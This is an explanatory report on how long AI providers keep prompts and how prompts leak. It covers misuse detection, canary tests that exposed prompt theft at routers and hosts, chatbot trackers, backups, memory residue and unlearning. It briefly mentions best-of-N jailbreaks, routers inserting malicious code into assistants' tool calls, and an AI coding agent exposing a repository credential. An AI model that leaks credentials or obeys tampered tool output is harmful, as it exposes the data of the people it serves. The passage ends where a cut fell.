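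Anthropic's examples of misuse require very different retention periods to detect. A program can send hundreds of variations of a prompt within an hour, so one day of storage would be enough to catch most best-of-N jailbreaking. An espionage campaign may last months, so 30 days of data would show only part of it. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic argues for storing data for a "meaningful period of time" and does not claim that the period has to be 30 days. The announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also doesn't specify the period of traffic that the scans cover, which an attacker would need to know to space out requests.

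The argument also doesn't prove that a provider has to store the text itself. Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some record, but that record could be derived from the text. For instance, the system could keep one suspicion score per account, raise it after each doubtful request and let it fall slowly. The score would reveal far less than the prompts.

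A provider can't reinterpret a score later, though. Suppose someone asks on the first day which backup software a hospital uses. The classifier classifies the question as ordinary and adds nothing to the score. On the twentieth day, the same account asks how to disable that software without setting off an alert. The first question now matters, but the score doesn't record it. Stored text helps most with patterns that nobody thought to look for in advance.

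Keeping prompts longer also exposes more of them to theft. The example firm sends ten million prompts a year, so a provider that kept them for 30 days would hold about 820,000 at a time. If each contained five excerpts from mail and files, a thief who copied the store would get about 4.1 million excerpts. With a seven-day period, the store would hold about 190,000 prompts. A short period protects less well against a thief who stays in the system and copies prompts as they arrive. A thief who stayed for 90 days could collect 90 days of traffic even if the provider stored nothing.

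The amount of stored data grows in proportion to the retention period, but the benefit probably doesn't. Extending retention from 30 to 60 days doubles what a thief can take, but it helps detect only attacks that last longer than 30 days. A provider would need to know how long real attacks last to choose a period based on evidence. Neither company gave such figures when it announced its system.

If each customer keeps its own logs, the total amount of stored text is the same, but one theft from the provider can't expose every customer. The added risk for the example firm may be modest, because a cloud company may already hold the mail the excerpts came from. But the firm now has to protect the logs itself, and a court could order it to preserve or produce them.

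Since September, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR in their own internal applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them. This weakens its claim that storage is essential, since it evidently considered the risk acceptable for selected firms over some months. Those firms may be less likely than others to misuse a model, and the filters that check each request stayed on. But an honest firm's access key can still be stolen, which was one of the main reasons for the storage rule.

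### What has shipped and who can check it

Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists it as a form of zero data retention for customers who set up their own storage. It is meant for business and API customers, so the data settings for Free, Plus and Pro accounts have not changed.

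Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers on 23 November. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, when the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations. The customer's security staff look up those conversations in their own storage and report back to Anthropic. The case contains no prompts or answers, so a firm can pass it to its other security software without copying confidential text.

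The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's Foundry is due to follow. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

The public evidence that these systems work comes mostly from the companies that built them. OpenAI's documentation refers to a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic has one on its privacy controls and the threats to retained data. A customer's engineers can use such papers to look for flaws in the design, but the papers can't prove that the software in use matches it. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried Anthropic's system before the beta, and Microsoft and Databricks were among OpenAI's early testers. Neither company's announcement included a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

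OpenAI's general security certificates don't verify Private Safety Processing either. In January 2026, seven months before previewing it, OpenAI reported that it had passed a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls on security and confidentiality. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with derived signals, but thinks verifying it is the hard part.

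Hardware may eventually make some of these promises easier to check. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model is processing them. It uses confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't look into. Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests it handles in the cloud. The processor can also produce a signed statement of exactly which program it is running, which a customer can check before sending anything. This is called remote attestation.

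In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues that such methods offer stronger guarantees than a written policy alone. He lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the signed statement identifies only one version of a program. Each time OpenAI changes the software, someone outside the company has to examine the new version, or customers must again rely on OpenAI's word.

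## How have stored and forwarded prompts been exposed?

Customers can rarely inspect how a provider handles their data, but they can put something traceable in a prompt and watch where it appears. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, did this with nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026. Strangers used some of the planted secrets within hours, and one appeared in an office chat in China more than three weeks later. Prompts have also leaked for more ordinary reasons, such as advertising software on chatbot websites and storage with no password.

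### A chain of companies

A router is a service that passes a customer's request to one of many inference providers. Developers like routers because they can use hundreds of models with one account and one access key. The provider may run the model itself, act as a reseller, or forward the request to the company that developed the model.

Suppose the example firm's developers connect its assistant to a router to save money. The purchasing manager's question about her packaging contract, along with four emails and a draft of the contract, might then pass through the router, a reseller and a hosting company. Encryption protects the text between companies, but each company normally decrypts it on arrival and could read or copy it. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, some marketplaces send traffic to the lowest bidder, so the contract could go to whichever company offers the lowest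 price.

Moore's team put canaries in their prompts, the same kind of bait the example firm could plant in its mailboxes. Every request carried a one-time web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that some canaries were links to private code repositories, and that each secret went to one provider in one request. If anyone later opened the address or tried the key, the researchers could identify the prompt it came from, the model the prompt was for and the route it had taken.

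The team often first had to work out which route a request took. A failed request sometimes came back with one company's error message inside another's, and a server that downloaded an image for the model revealed its own address. The team used such clues to map about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it couldn't identify.

A canary can identify the route that leaked, but not which company on it was responsible. To narrow the search, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. Suppose 1,000 requests go straight to a host and another 1,000 reach it through a reseller, and strangers then use 20 of the secrets, all from the second group. If the host leaked both groups equally, the chance of that pattern would be about one in a million, so the leak is almost certainly at the reseller or on the way through it.

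### What happened to the bait

Moore found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers. In the largest case, they stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests with them, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The attackers looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense, and tried to create their own users so they could return. By November their tools included ARTEX, an AI system for finding and exploiting weaknesses. None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them, Under30CEO reports.

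The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model. Moore infers from this that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. Deleting prompts after the model answers would not prevent such copying.

Several resellers on one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging. Moore concluded that some had logged the prompts and that the data had reached people who then used the test credentials.

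VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes a separate study in which 17 free routers used AWS keys that the researchers had planted, and one router used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency. Nine routers, one of them a paid service, inserted malicious code into the tool calls they sent back. A hostile router can therefore read the data it receives and also change what an assistant does.

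### Links visited despite zero retention

Moore also recorded visits to his secret links by a Chinese AI developer's systems. According to UA.News, these visits followed more than half of the requests sent to the developer's models between July and October, and about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR. Dragos did not name the developer when it published its findings on 19 November. Moore later told Reuters that it was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*.

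The visits usually came two or three days after the request, from an internet connection in Singapore. They happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, and not when another company ran MiniMax's models on its own machines, so the models weren't opening the links.

One link appeared in a chat channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging platform, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that the first visit from China came 24 days after the request. The researchers also saw unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but could not establish that anyone in Russia had opened them.

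MiniMax said its security system had collected and stored web links from messages that reached it through other providers, and had automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. It said it hadn't kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and stopped the practice, and had found no evidence of disclosure to third parties in the requests it examined.

This explanation fits the regular visits from Singapore, but it less easily explains the link on Feishu. An employee may have innocently posted a suspicious-looking address for colleagues to examine, but somebody would still have kept part of a customer's prompt for more than three weeks and shown it to other people. A security purpose also doesn't excuse the storage if the customer was promised that nothing would be stored.

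MiniMax may never have made those customers that promise, though. They had chosen the privacy setting at a router or hosting company, which then forwarded their requests. According to Moore, a privacy flag binds only the first company that receives a request.

### What a canary proves

When a canary is used, a person or a program almost certainly extracted it from that prompt or from a copy. This doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, since software may have opened the link, as MiniMax says its system did. The use of the AWS keys is stronger evidence of bad intent. Some security software tests whether a key it finds still works, but it has no reason to create new users in the account.

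A canary provides little evidence of what else the attackers took. Dragos believes they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed these alongside the canaries. This inference is reasonable, since an attacker copying requests on arrival had no obvious way to tell which were tests. But nobody has published a count of the real prompts or of any harm to the people who sent them.

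An unused canary proves even less, because a thief may not try every key it copies. If a thief copies everything but tries only one key in 100, the example firm has about a 10% chance of detecting the theft by sending ten canaries through that provider, and it would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Some of the routers that VPNCentral describes misbehaved only after a customer had sent 50 requests, so a short test would not have caught them.

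The results also can't establish a leak rate for the industry, because Dragos chose the routes and a small number of bad ones may account for most of the leaks. As Techno-Science points out, the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose their conversations. It also provides no evidence that a firm that contracts directly with a large provider faces the same risk.

Dragos sells security services and gains from alarming findings, but it would earn nothing from much of its advice, which is to run models on your own machines, buy directly from a major provider, choose a router's providers yourself, or plant canaries, which are available free. Statements from the companies involved also support its main claims. MiniMax acknowledged opening links, and three hosting companies published their own disclosures.

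### Removals and disclosures

OpenRouter, the router involved, said that nobody had broken into its own systems. It removed three providers, notified every customer who might have been affected and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint here is one provider's version of one model, so a single company can account for many. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that some of the 125 lost the status only as a precaution, so the number doesn't measure how many endpoints leaked. The endpoints can regain ZDR status if they pass new checks, and OpenRouter has adopted Dragos' canary method as a permanent test of where requests really go.

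Reports conflict on which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita, but they draw on the same BleepingComputer article, so they count as one source. Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the providers, and that the disclosures by those three companies aren't linked to the removals. The number of disclosures matches the number of removals, which suggests that these were the providers removed, but this remains unconfirmed.

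What the three companies disclosed is less disputed:

| Company | Cause | Prompts affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Some sent to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and obtained application credentials from it | Requests from OpenRouter to a DeepSeek V4 Flash model | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
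| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | Some sent to MiniMax models | 28 May to 11 November |

Phala's dates fit the theft of about 200 keys in late October, but they don't prove that Phala was the provider involved. Dragos counted at least three hosts with signs of a break-in, but only Together AI and Phala describe theft by an outsider. Either a third host has not yet disclosed a break-in, or Dragos counted something that these companies describe differently.

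A firm trying to manage this risk could have picked Novita so that a company other than MiniMax would run the model. Novita's mistake would still have sent some of the firm's prompts to MiniMax for more than five months.

Atlas Cloud, a US provider, had a similar problem without a routing mistake. It had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data out of China. After Moore's findings, it stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who had used three of its models to treat any secrets they had submitted as potentially exposed. The other companies also advised customers to replace such secrets, which works for access keys but not for information such as the terms of the example firm's packaging contract.

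### Trackers on chatbot pages

A prompt can also leak from the web page where the user types it, before it reaches any model. Many chatbot sites include trackers, which are scripts from advertising and analytics companies that run in the user's browser and send information directly to those companies. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot platforms, 25 for general use and 17 specialised in education, health or law.

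In May 2026 the researchers opened free accounts on the general sites, asked about the weather in one chat and dentists in another, and then moved between the two. Puppeteer, a testing tool, ran the browser and recorded everything the browser sent. On the specialised sites they asked about more sensitive topics, such as anxiety or immigration status. They then searched the traffic to tracking companies for the exact prompts and the titles the sites gave the conversations.

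To find out how the text got there, they retested nine of the leaking general sites with VisibleV8, a version of the Chromium browser that logs what every script on a page does. They made separate runs for sending a prompt, opening an old chat, deleting one, scrolling, and clicking on something unrelated, then compared the runs to see which action caused a leak. The log also showed which script had sent the text and which part of the page that script had read.

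Bekos and colleagues found that 21 of the 42 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Both totals appear to count iAsk twice, because the table of leaks lists its study and companion modes separately. Counting the site once would reduce the totals to 20 and eight.

Most of these leaks come from a design that is harmless on a shop's website, where an analytics script reads a page title such as "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site treats each conversation as a page and bases its title on the user's first message, so the same script picks up a summary of what the user asked. You.com put the whole prompt in the page's web address, which trackers also read. Each prompt on You.com led to an average of 92 requests to Google containing the prompt.

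Microsoft's Clarity, which lets a site's owner replay a visit, reads much more of the page. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it captured the user's prompt from the input box before the conversation had a title.

A quick check may miss some of these leaks because they happen only after the user returns to an old chat. Six of the nine sites leaked when the user sent a prompt, but all nine leaked a chat's title when the user later reopened it. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

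Many of the recipients could also tell whose conversation it was. Of the 21 platforms that leaked titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and for 15 of them the same company received both. The address was often hashed, meaning the script had turned it into a fixed code. Hashing protects the user very little, because a company with its own list of email addresses can compute the same codes and look for matches. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the user's email in the same request to Meta and ByteDance.

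Suppose the example firm's head of HR asks a free chatbot about redundancy pay because the northern plant is about to close. A site of this kind might title the chat "Redundancy at northern plant" and send that title and her email address to an advertising company. The firm's prompt filter would not check the chat because she didn't use the firm's assistant, and the firm's agreement with its own provider would not cover it.

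The researchers saw the text leave the browser but not what the recipients did with it, so the study is evidence of exposure but not of misuse. They tested from the eastern United States and accepted all tracking. A user who refused consent might leak less. They also didn't test paid or business versions. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study, and TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers notified it, so the findings for those three are out of date. The speed of the fixes suggests the problem isn't hard to solve.

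*Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of 20 popular chatbots, had similar results. It found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company in a normal session. Three sent Clarity the plain text of prompts and parts of the answers. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or ID number.

LeakyLM, a research project on the same problem, found that Grok and Perplexity sent the web addresses of conversations to trackers and that, by default, anyone who had such an address could often open the conversation. In those cases, a tracking company could fetch the text without being sent it.

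### Shared chats in search results

In July 2026, Google and Bing search results included conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had shared by link. The sharing feature publishes a copy of the chat on a public web page, though most people who use it probably mean to share the chat with one colleague. According to Business Standard, which draws partly on reporting by WIRED, the listed chats included company documents, performance reviews, medical information and access keys. The chats were exposed without a break-in, and press reports brought the problem to light. Business Standard reports no cases of misuse, but misuse could have gone unreported because a stranger who found a working key would have had no reason to disclose it.

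The cause was a confusion between two instructions that a site can give a search engine. A robots.txt file is a request not to fetch certain pages, and a "noindex" tag is an instruction not to list them. Anthropic used robots.txt, but the shared pages reportedly had no noindex tag. A search engine that obeys robots.txt can still list a page's address if it finds a link to the page elsewhere on the web. It also can't read a noindex tag on a page it isn't allowed to fetch, so Anthropic would have had to add the tag and also let search engines fetch the pages.

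Google's spokesperson said Anthropic was responsible, since site owners decide what search engines may list. Ravindra Baviskar of the security company Sophos agreed that platforms bear most of the responsibility, and blamed the exposure on design and default settings rather than user error. The industry had warning from similar exposures in 2025, when Google reportedly listed just under 600 Claude conversations. Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats also appeared in search results that August, and OpenAI then withdrew the feature that had made its chats searchable.

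### Storage left open

302.ai is another intermediary that gives customers access to models from several developers. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that they had found 17.6 million 302.ai files in cloud storage that anyone could read. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that these included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts and answers, some of which contained home addresses and dates of birth. The files also included over 26,000 compressed archives with conversation summaries and users' attached files.

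Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the 22.7 terabytes. The total size is therefore a poor measure of the harm, because text takes up little space and the most sensitive material was probably in the remaining 2%.

The data went offline after the researchers contacted the company. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything. That lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider who finds open storage can't see who else has accessed it. The owner can find out only if it was logging access at the time.

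Some of the logs came from a sex-doll maker's customer-service chatbot. The company's customers had presumably never heard of 302.ai and probably could not have checked its storage before asking for help.

Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an earlier case, in which Vyro AI, the maker of the image app ImagineArt and two chatbots, left a server open. The server held a much shorter span of logs, only two to seven days at any time, but search engines for internet-connected devices had listed it in mid-February 2025, and the researchers didn't find it until 22 April. The logs contained users' prompts and access tokens, which are codes that keep a user logged in. Anyone who copied a token could have taken over the account and read its full chat history, including chats older than the logs.

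### When one user receives another's data

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users began seeing the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation four days later. The cause was a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch data from a cache. ChatGPT's servers reused their connections to the cache. If somebody cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it.

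In one ChatGPT incident, a cancelled request could leave behind a reply that then went to the next request. This normally caused an error, but sometimes the leftover reply was of the type the next request expected, and the user saw someone else's data. A change OpenAI made on the morning of the incident greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users may also have seen the first message of another person's new conversation. OpenAI found that the fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

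The permission check would have passed in each case, because the software requested the right user's data but received someone else's. The affected users saw data at random, which limited the harm because nobody could target a particular person.

### Which leaks would a shorter period have reduced?

If a store keeps prompts for R days and a thief has access to it for T days, he can copy up to this many days of prompts:

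D = R + T

A thief who visited Vyro AI's server once could have taken at most seven days of logs, but one who returned every other day from mid-February to 22 April could have collected about 73 days. If the company had kept logs for only one day, a single visit would have yielded one day of logs, but daily visits over the same period would still have yielded 67.

With zero retention, R is 0 and only T remains. Phala's attacker had access to the server for between 2 and 19 days, depending on which of the company's dates is right. Every prompt that passed through the server in that time was at risk, regardless of what Phala had promised about storage.

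| Case | Who found it | How long it lasted | Known misuse | Effect of a shorter retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at hosts | Dragos | From mid-July, with bait still in use in November | Attackers used planted keys | Little where they copied requests on arrival |
| Together AI's stored samples | Disclosed by the company | Prompts from June and July | An outsider downloaded them | Possibly large |
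| Resellers' logs | Dragos | During the test | Strangers used test credentials | None if the reseller ignores it |
| Links at MiniMax | Dragos | At least July to October | None established | None, since some customers had already asked for zero |
| Trackers | Bekos and colleagues | Measured in May 2026 | None established | None at the chatbot company |
| Shared Claude chats | Press reports | Until delisted or withdrawn | None reported | Large if links expired |
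| 302.ai | Cybernews | Start date unclear | None found | Large |
| Vyro AI | Cybernews | At least two months | Unknown | Large for one visit, small for repeated ones |
| ChatGPT fault | Users | Hours | Users saw strangers' data | Little |

If the outsider downloaded Together AI's samples after August, a strict 30-day retention limit would have left nothing from June or July to take. But somebody had set these samples aside, and such copies are easily left out of a rule written for the main logs.

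The 302.ai archive is the clearest example of data that nobody needed to keep in that form. An intermediary like 302.ai has little use for a customer-service chat once the customer has the answer. If 302.ai had deleted chats after a week, the researchers would have found only the most recent week of chats.

For shared chats, the relevant period is how long the link works. The purchasing manager's colleague will probably read a shared conversation within a few days, so a link that expired after 30 days would rarely inconvenience anyone. A search engine might still hold a copy for a while after the link expired.

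At MiniMax, customers had already chosen the shortest possible retention period, but their instruction was not passed on. Changing a setting from 30 days to zero would therefore not have helped them. Deletion within a day would have prevented the visits two or three days later and the appearance of a link on Feishu after 24 days.

Deleting everything would also have made these leaks harder to respond to. OpenRouter could warn the customers at risk only because it knew which providers had received their requests. Knowing this requires a record of each request's customer, provider and time, but not its text.

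## What should a retention policy govern?

A firm's retention policy sets out whether it keeps the text of requests or only a record of where they went. For each type of record, the policy covers what the firm keeps and why, where and how long it is stored, who may read it, which other companies receive it, and whether anyone may train a model on it. It also covers what can suspend deletion and how the firm checks that a deletion worked.

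### Records, purposes and periods

A retention policy should set separate rules for prompts, answers, uploaded files, tool results, assistant memory, search indexes, filter alarms and backups, because the firm needs them for different reasons and for different lengths of time. A policy that covers only chats would miss most of the data left behind by the purchasing manager's question.

Under the storage limitation principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires. This affects prompts about colleagues, suppliers and appraisals, which contain plenty of personal data. In 2025, 32 data-protection authorities that cooperate in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) questioned 764 organisations about how they handle deletion. The EDPB's report on the results, *Implementation of the right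 to erasure by controllers* (2026), describes one organisation that couldn't tell which retention period belonged to which activity, so it applied the longest one to everything. If the example firm had to keep invoices for six years and kept prompts just as long, it would end up holding 60 million prompts.

The EDPB mentions as good practice a "data deletion matrix", a table that matches each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. Filling in the table also shows which part of a record the firm needs. An engineer fixing a bad answer needs the full prompt, but usually only for a few days. A security officer checking which mailboxes an intruder reached last spring needs the user, the time, the items retrieved, the tools called and the provider, all of which an event log can record without storing the text. A year's event log for the example firm would have ten million entries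 and, at five excerpts per prompt, 50 million references to items. The log should identify items by number, because a title such as "Redundancy at northern plant" reveals too much.

Filter alarms need their own retention rule because they tend to collect sensitive text. The filter in the earlier example raises about 400 false alarms a day, so keeping flagged text for 30 working days would put about 12,000 harmless prompts in a store meant for attacks. A credential scanner is worse, since an alarm that quotes the matched text copies a working password into the alarm log. The scanner should instead record the type of secret and where it appeared.

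### Readers, places and recipients

Because the full application log bypasses mailbox permissions, the policy should name the few people who may read it, state what they may look for and require a record of every access. Without such limits, a department head could use a log set up to investigate attacks to see what his staff ask about pay.

As with OpenAI's API, storage on Google's Gemini platform for businesses depends on which features the customer turns on, according to Business Standard. Google may keep prompts and outputs for 30 days when answers draw on Google Maps, and some derived queries for up to three days when they draw on Google Search. It also caches data in memory for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. A developer who adds a map to the assistant could therefore turn zero retention into 30 days of storage without changing any retention setting, so the policy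 should say who may enable new features.

A retention policy should also list every company that receives prompts, including those a router forwards them to, because a promise from the first company may not bind the next. The contract can require each company to pass on deletion requests and confirm that it has acted on them. The confirmation is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't prove that the data has been deleted.

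The firm has to decide separately whether data may be used to train a model, and it has to do so before training starts. Even if it later deletes a log, it may have no reliable way to remove the same text from a trained model.

### How much a shorter period protects

An intruder who can read stored and live prompts gets R + T days of them, the retention period plus the time he has access. With n prompts a day, the number exposed is:

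N = n(R + T)

The table applies this to the example firm, with n = 40,000 and an intruder who stays for 20 days. It counts only working days. Over 30 calendar days, weekends and holidays would reduce the stored amount from 1.2 million to about 820,000.

| Retention period | Already stored when the intruder arrives | Sent during the next 20 days | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
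| 7 days | 280,000 | 800,000 | 1,080,000 |
| None | 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 |

A shorter retention period reduces the number of past prompts an intruder can read, but it doesn't stop him from intercepting live traffic. Cutting retention from 30 days to seven protects 920,000 prompts, and cutting it from seven days to zero protects another 280,000. After that, the firm can reduce exposure further only by finding the intruder sooner or by sending less data in each prompt. If it removed him after five days, he would see 1.4 million prompts with 30-day retention and 200,000 with none.

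Logs help firms find intruders, so shorter retention could lengthen T. A firm that stored no prompts and took 50 days to notice an intruder would lose two million prompts, as many as a firm that stored them for 30 days and noticed after 20. Judged only by the number of prompts lost, a 30-day log of full prompts is worth keeping only if it shortens an intrusion by more than 30 days. That is a large reduction, especially when an event log might reveal the same intruder. But full logs also help the firm establish what the intruder took, which this comparison leaves out.

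The sum also treats all prompts as equally harmful if exposed. The price in a sealed bid may be worthless to a thief once the contract is awarded, while a prompt about an employee's illness stays sensitive for years.

### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting a conversation can leave behind records that the software derived from it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), these include summaries, stored "lessons" and search indexes.

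Search indexes often keep the data of deleted entries. Many store each passage's vector in a network, linked to similar vectors, and find matches by following the links. Removing a vector would break some of those paths, so the database usually just marks the entry as deleted and stops returning it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered "deleted" vectors from the raw files of all three implementations they examined. With vectors made from photographs of faces, they picked the right person at the first attempt in up to 99% of cases.

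This requires access to the index files, which an ordinary user of the assistant wouldn't have but somebody who stole a disk or a backup would. To prevent it, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypt the vectors and destroy the key when the database deletes them. This cut the observed recovery of personal data to 0% and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. The same method can make old backups unreadable, as long as the firm doesn't also keep the key in them.

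Assistant memory creates plain-language copies of messages. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant an invented secret code, had the software add it to a summary, and then deleted the original message. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a single direct question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. An otherwise identical assistant that had never received the code never produced it, which rules out guessing.

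The leak in this test is hardly surprising, because the summary contained the message word for word. In a more worrying second experiment, the researchers left only the three parts of a code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three small models reconstructed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases, even though a search for the complete code would have found nothing to delete.

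Recovery fell to zero when the software removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message. That worked because the benchmark kept a perfect record of which summary came from which message. An office assistant that rewrites its notes every night may have no such record, and it's much harder to create one afterwards.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compares several levels of deletion, from removing only the raw text to replacing the secret in every store. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the paper's results as residue scores, where zero means the probes recovered nothing. Deleting only the raw record left scores of 0.20 and 0.22 on the two models tested. Writing new summaries roughly halved them, to 0.11 and 0.10. Only a full purge, or replacing the secret everywhere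 with a marker, brought them to zero.

Deleting everything derived from a message can still leave enough information elsewhere to deduce its secret. Suppose the head of HR tells the assistant that the northern plant is closing and later asks it to forget this. The lease, the cancelled boiler and the meetings with an employment lawyer are still in the firm's files. To test for this problem, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *MemCut*) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations in which ordinary messages, harmless one at a time, pointed to each secret when read together.

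After the researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, the assistants answered fewer questions about it. In one system, correct answers fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when the same models received all the surviving evidence directly, they worked out 85–99% of the secrets across the systems tested. The assistants often failed to answer only because their search hadn't found the right messages.

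The researchers then let a language model delete ten more messages, chosen from 20 that the assistant's own search had suggested. No secret required more than five well-chosen deletions, yet 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, mainly because the search missed much of the evidence. Widening the search helped more than deleting all 20 messages it had first suggested. Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to be deducible, so these percentages don't show how often real secrets can be deduced from the messages that remain. Still, an assistant's answer of "I don't know" is poor evidence that a secret has been deleted.

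A firm needs an intact backup after a ransomware attack, and the EDPB accepts that changing or deleting parts of one may be unwise. It expects the firm to track deletion requests and reapply them to any system it restores. Otherwise, if the manager deletes a chat on Tuesday and the server fails on Friday, restoring Monday's backup will bring the chat back. The firm needs a register of deletions that outlasts the backups and identifies records by number, since quoting the deleted text would create another copy.

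Backups also extend the total retention period. If a firm keeps a log for 30 days and each backup for another 30, a prompt can survive for 60 days. Half the authorities that responded to the EDPB raised concerns about deletion from backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for it.

Some organisations remove identifying details instead of deleting the data. The GDPR no longer applies if nobody can link the remaining data to a person, but several authorities found organisations that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which did not meet this standard. Free text such as prompts is especially hard to anonymise. For example, a question about the packaging supplier's contract can still identify the purchasing manager after their name is removed, because only one person handles that contract.

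### Removing data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Exact unlearning has a precise definition. Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Training involves some randomness, so U succeeds if its results have the same probability distribution as those of training without F:

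U(A(D), F) ~ A(D \ F)

Developers could meet this standard by retraining the model without F. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes this impractical for individual requests. A cheaper method divides the training data into parts and saves copies of the model during training, so developers can repeat only the affected work. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, the extra cost of this method is still prohibitive for large language models.

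Developers therefore use approximate methods. A common one continues training with a modified goal:

minimise J = −L(F) + λL(D \ F)

L is the model's average error on a set of text, and λ sets how much the remaining data matters. Because of the minus sign, training raises the error on F while keeping the error on the remaining data low. Training can do this without removing the information, for instance by teaching the model to refuse or answer wrongly when a question resembles F. A user who phrases the question differently may still get the original text.

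Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten information from models by using adversarial prompts, training the model a little further, sampling many answers, or storing its parameters at lower precision, according to a review by Xu and colleagues. A standard benchmark that asks direct questions would miss such failures. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) questions the common assumption that a good benchmark score means the information is inaccessible.

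Researchers can currently show that a model no longer produces certain text under certain tests and still performs well on other tasks, but they can't rule out that a future method will extract the text. They also can't always identify F. A fact about the example firm's contract might appear in a dozen other documents, so the model could still learn it from the rest if one were removed. Even a perfect result for the model would reveal nothing about the firm's indexes, caches or memory, which Xu and colleagues count among the main gaps in the evidence.

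The safest policy for the firm is to keep prompts out of training altogether. If it wants a model tailored to its business, it can train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside an unchanged general model. To remove a document, the firm would discard the adapter and train another from the remaining data. This would meet the exact definition with a manageable amount of computation, because the general model was never trained on the document. However, the firm would have to keep the remaining training data to do this, and that data needs a retention period too.

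### Checking that a deletion worked

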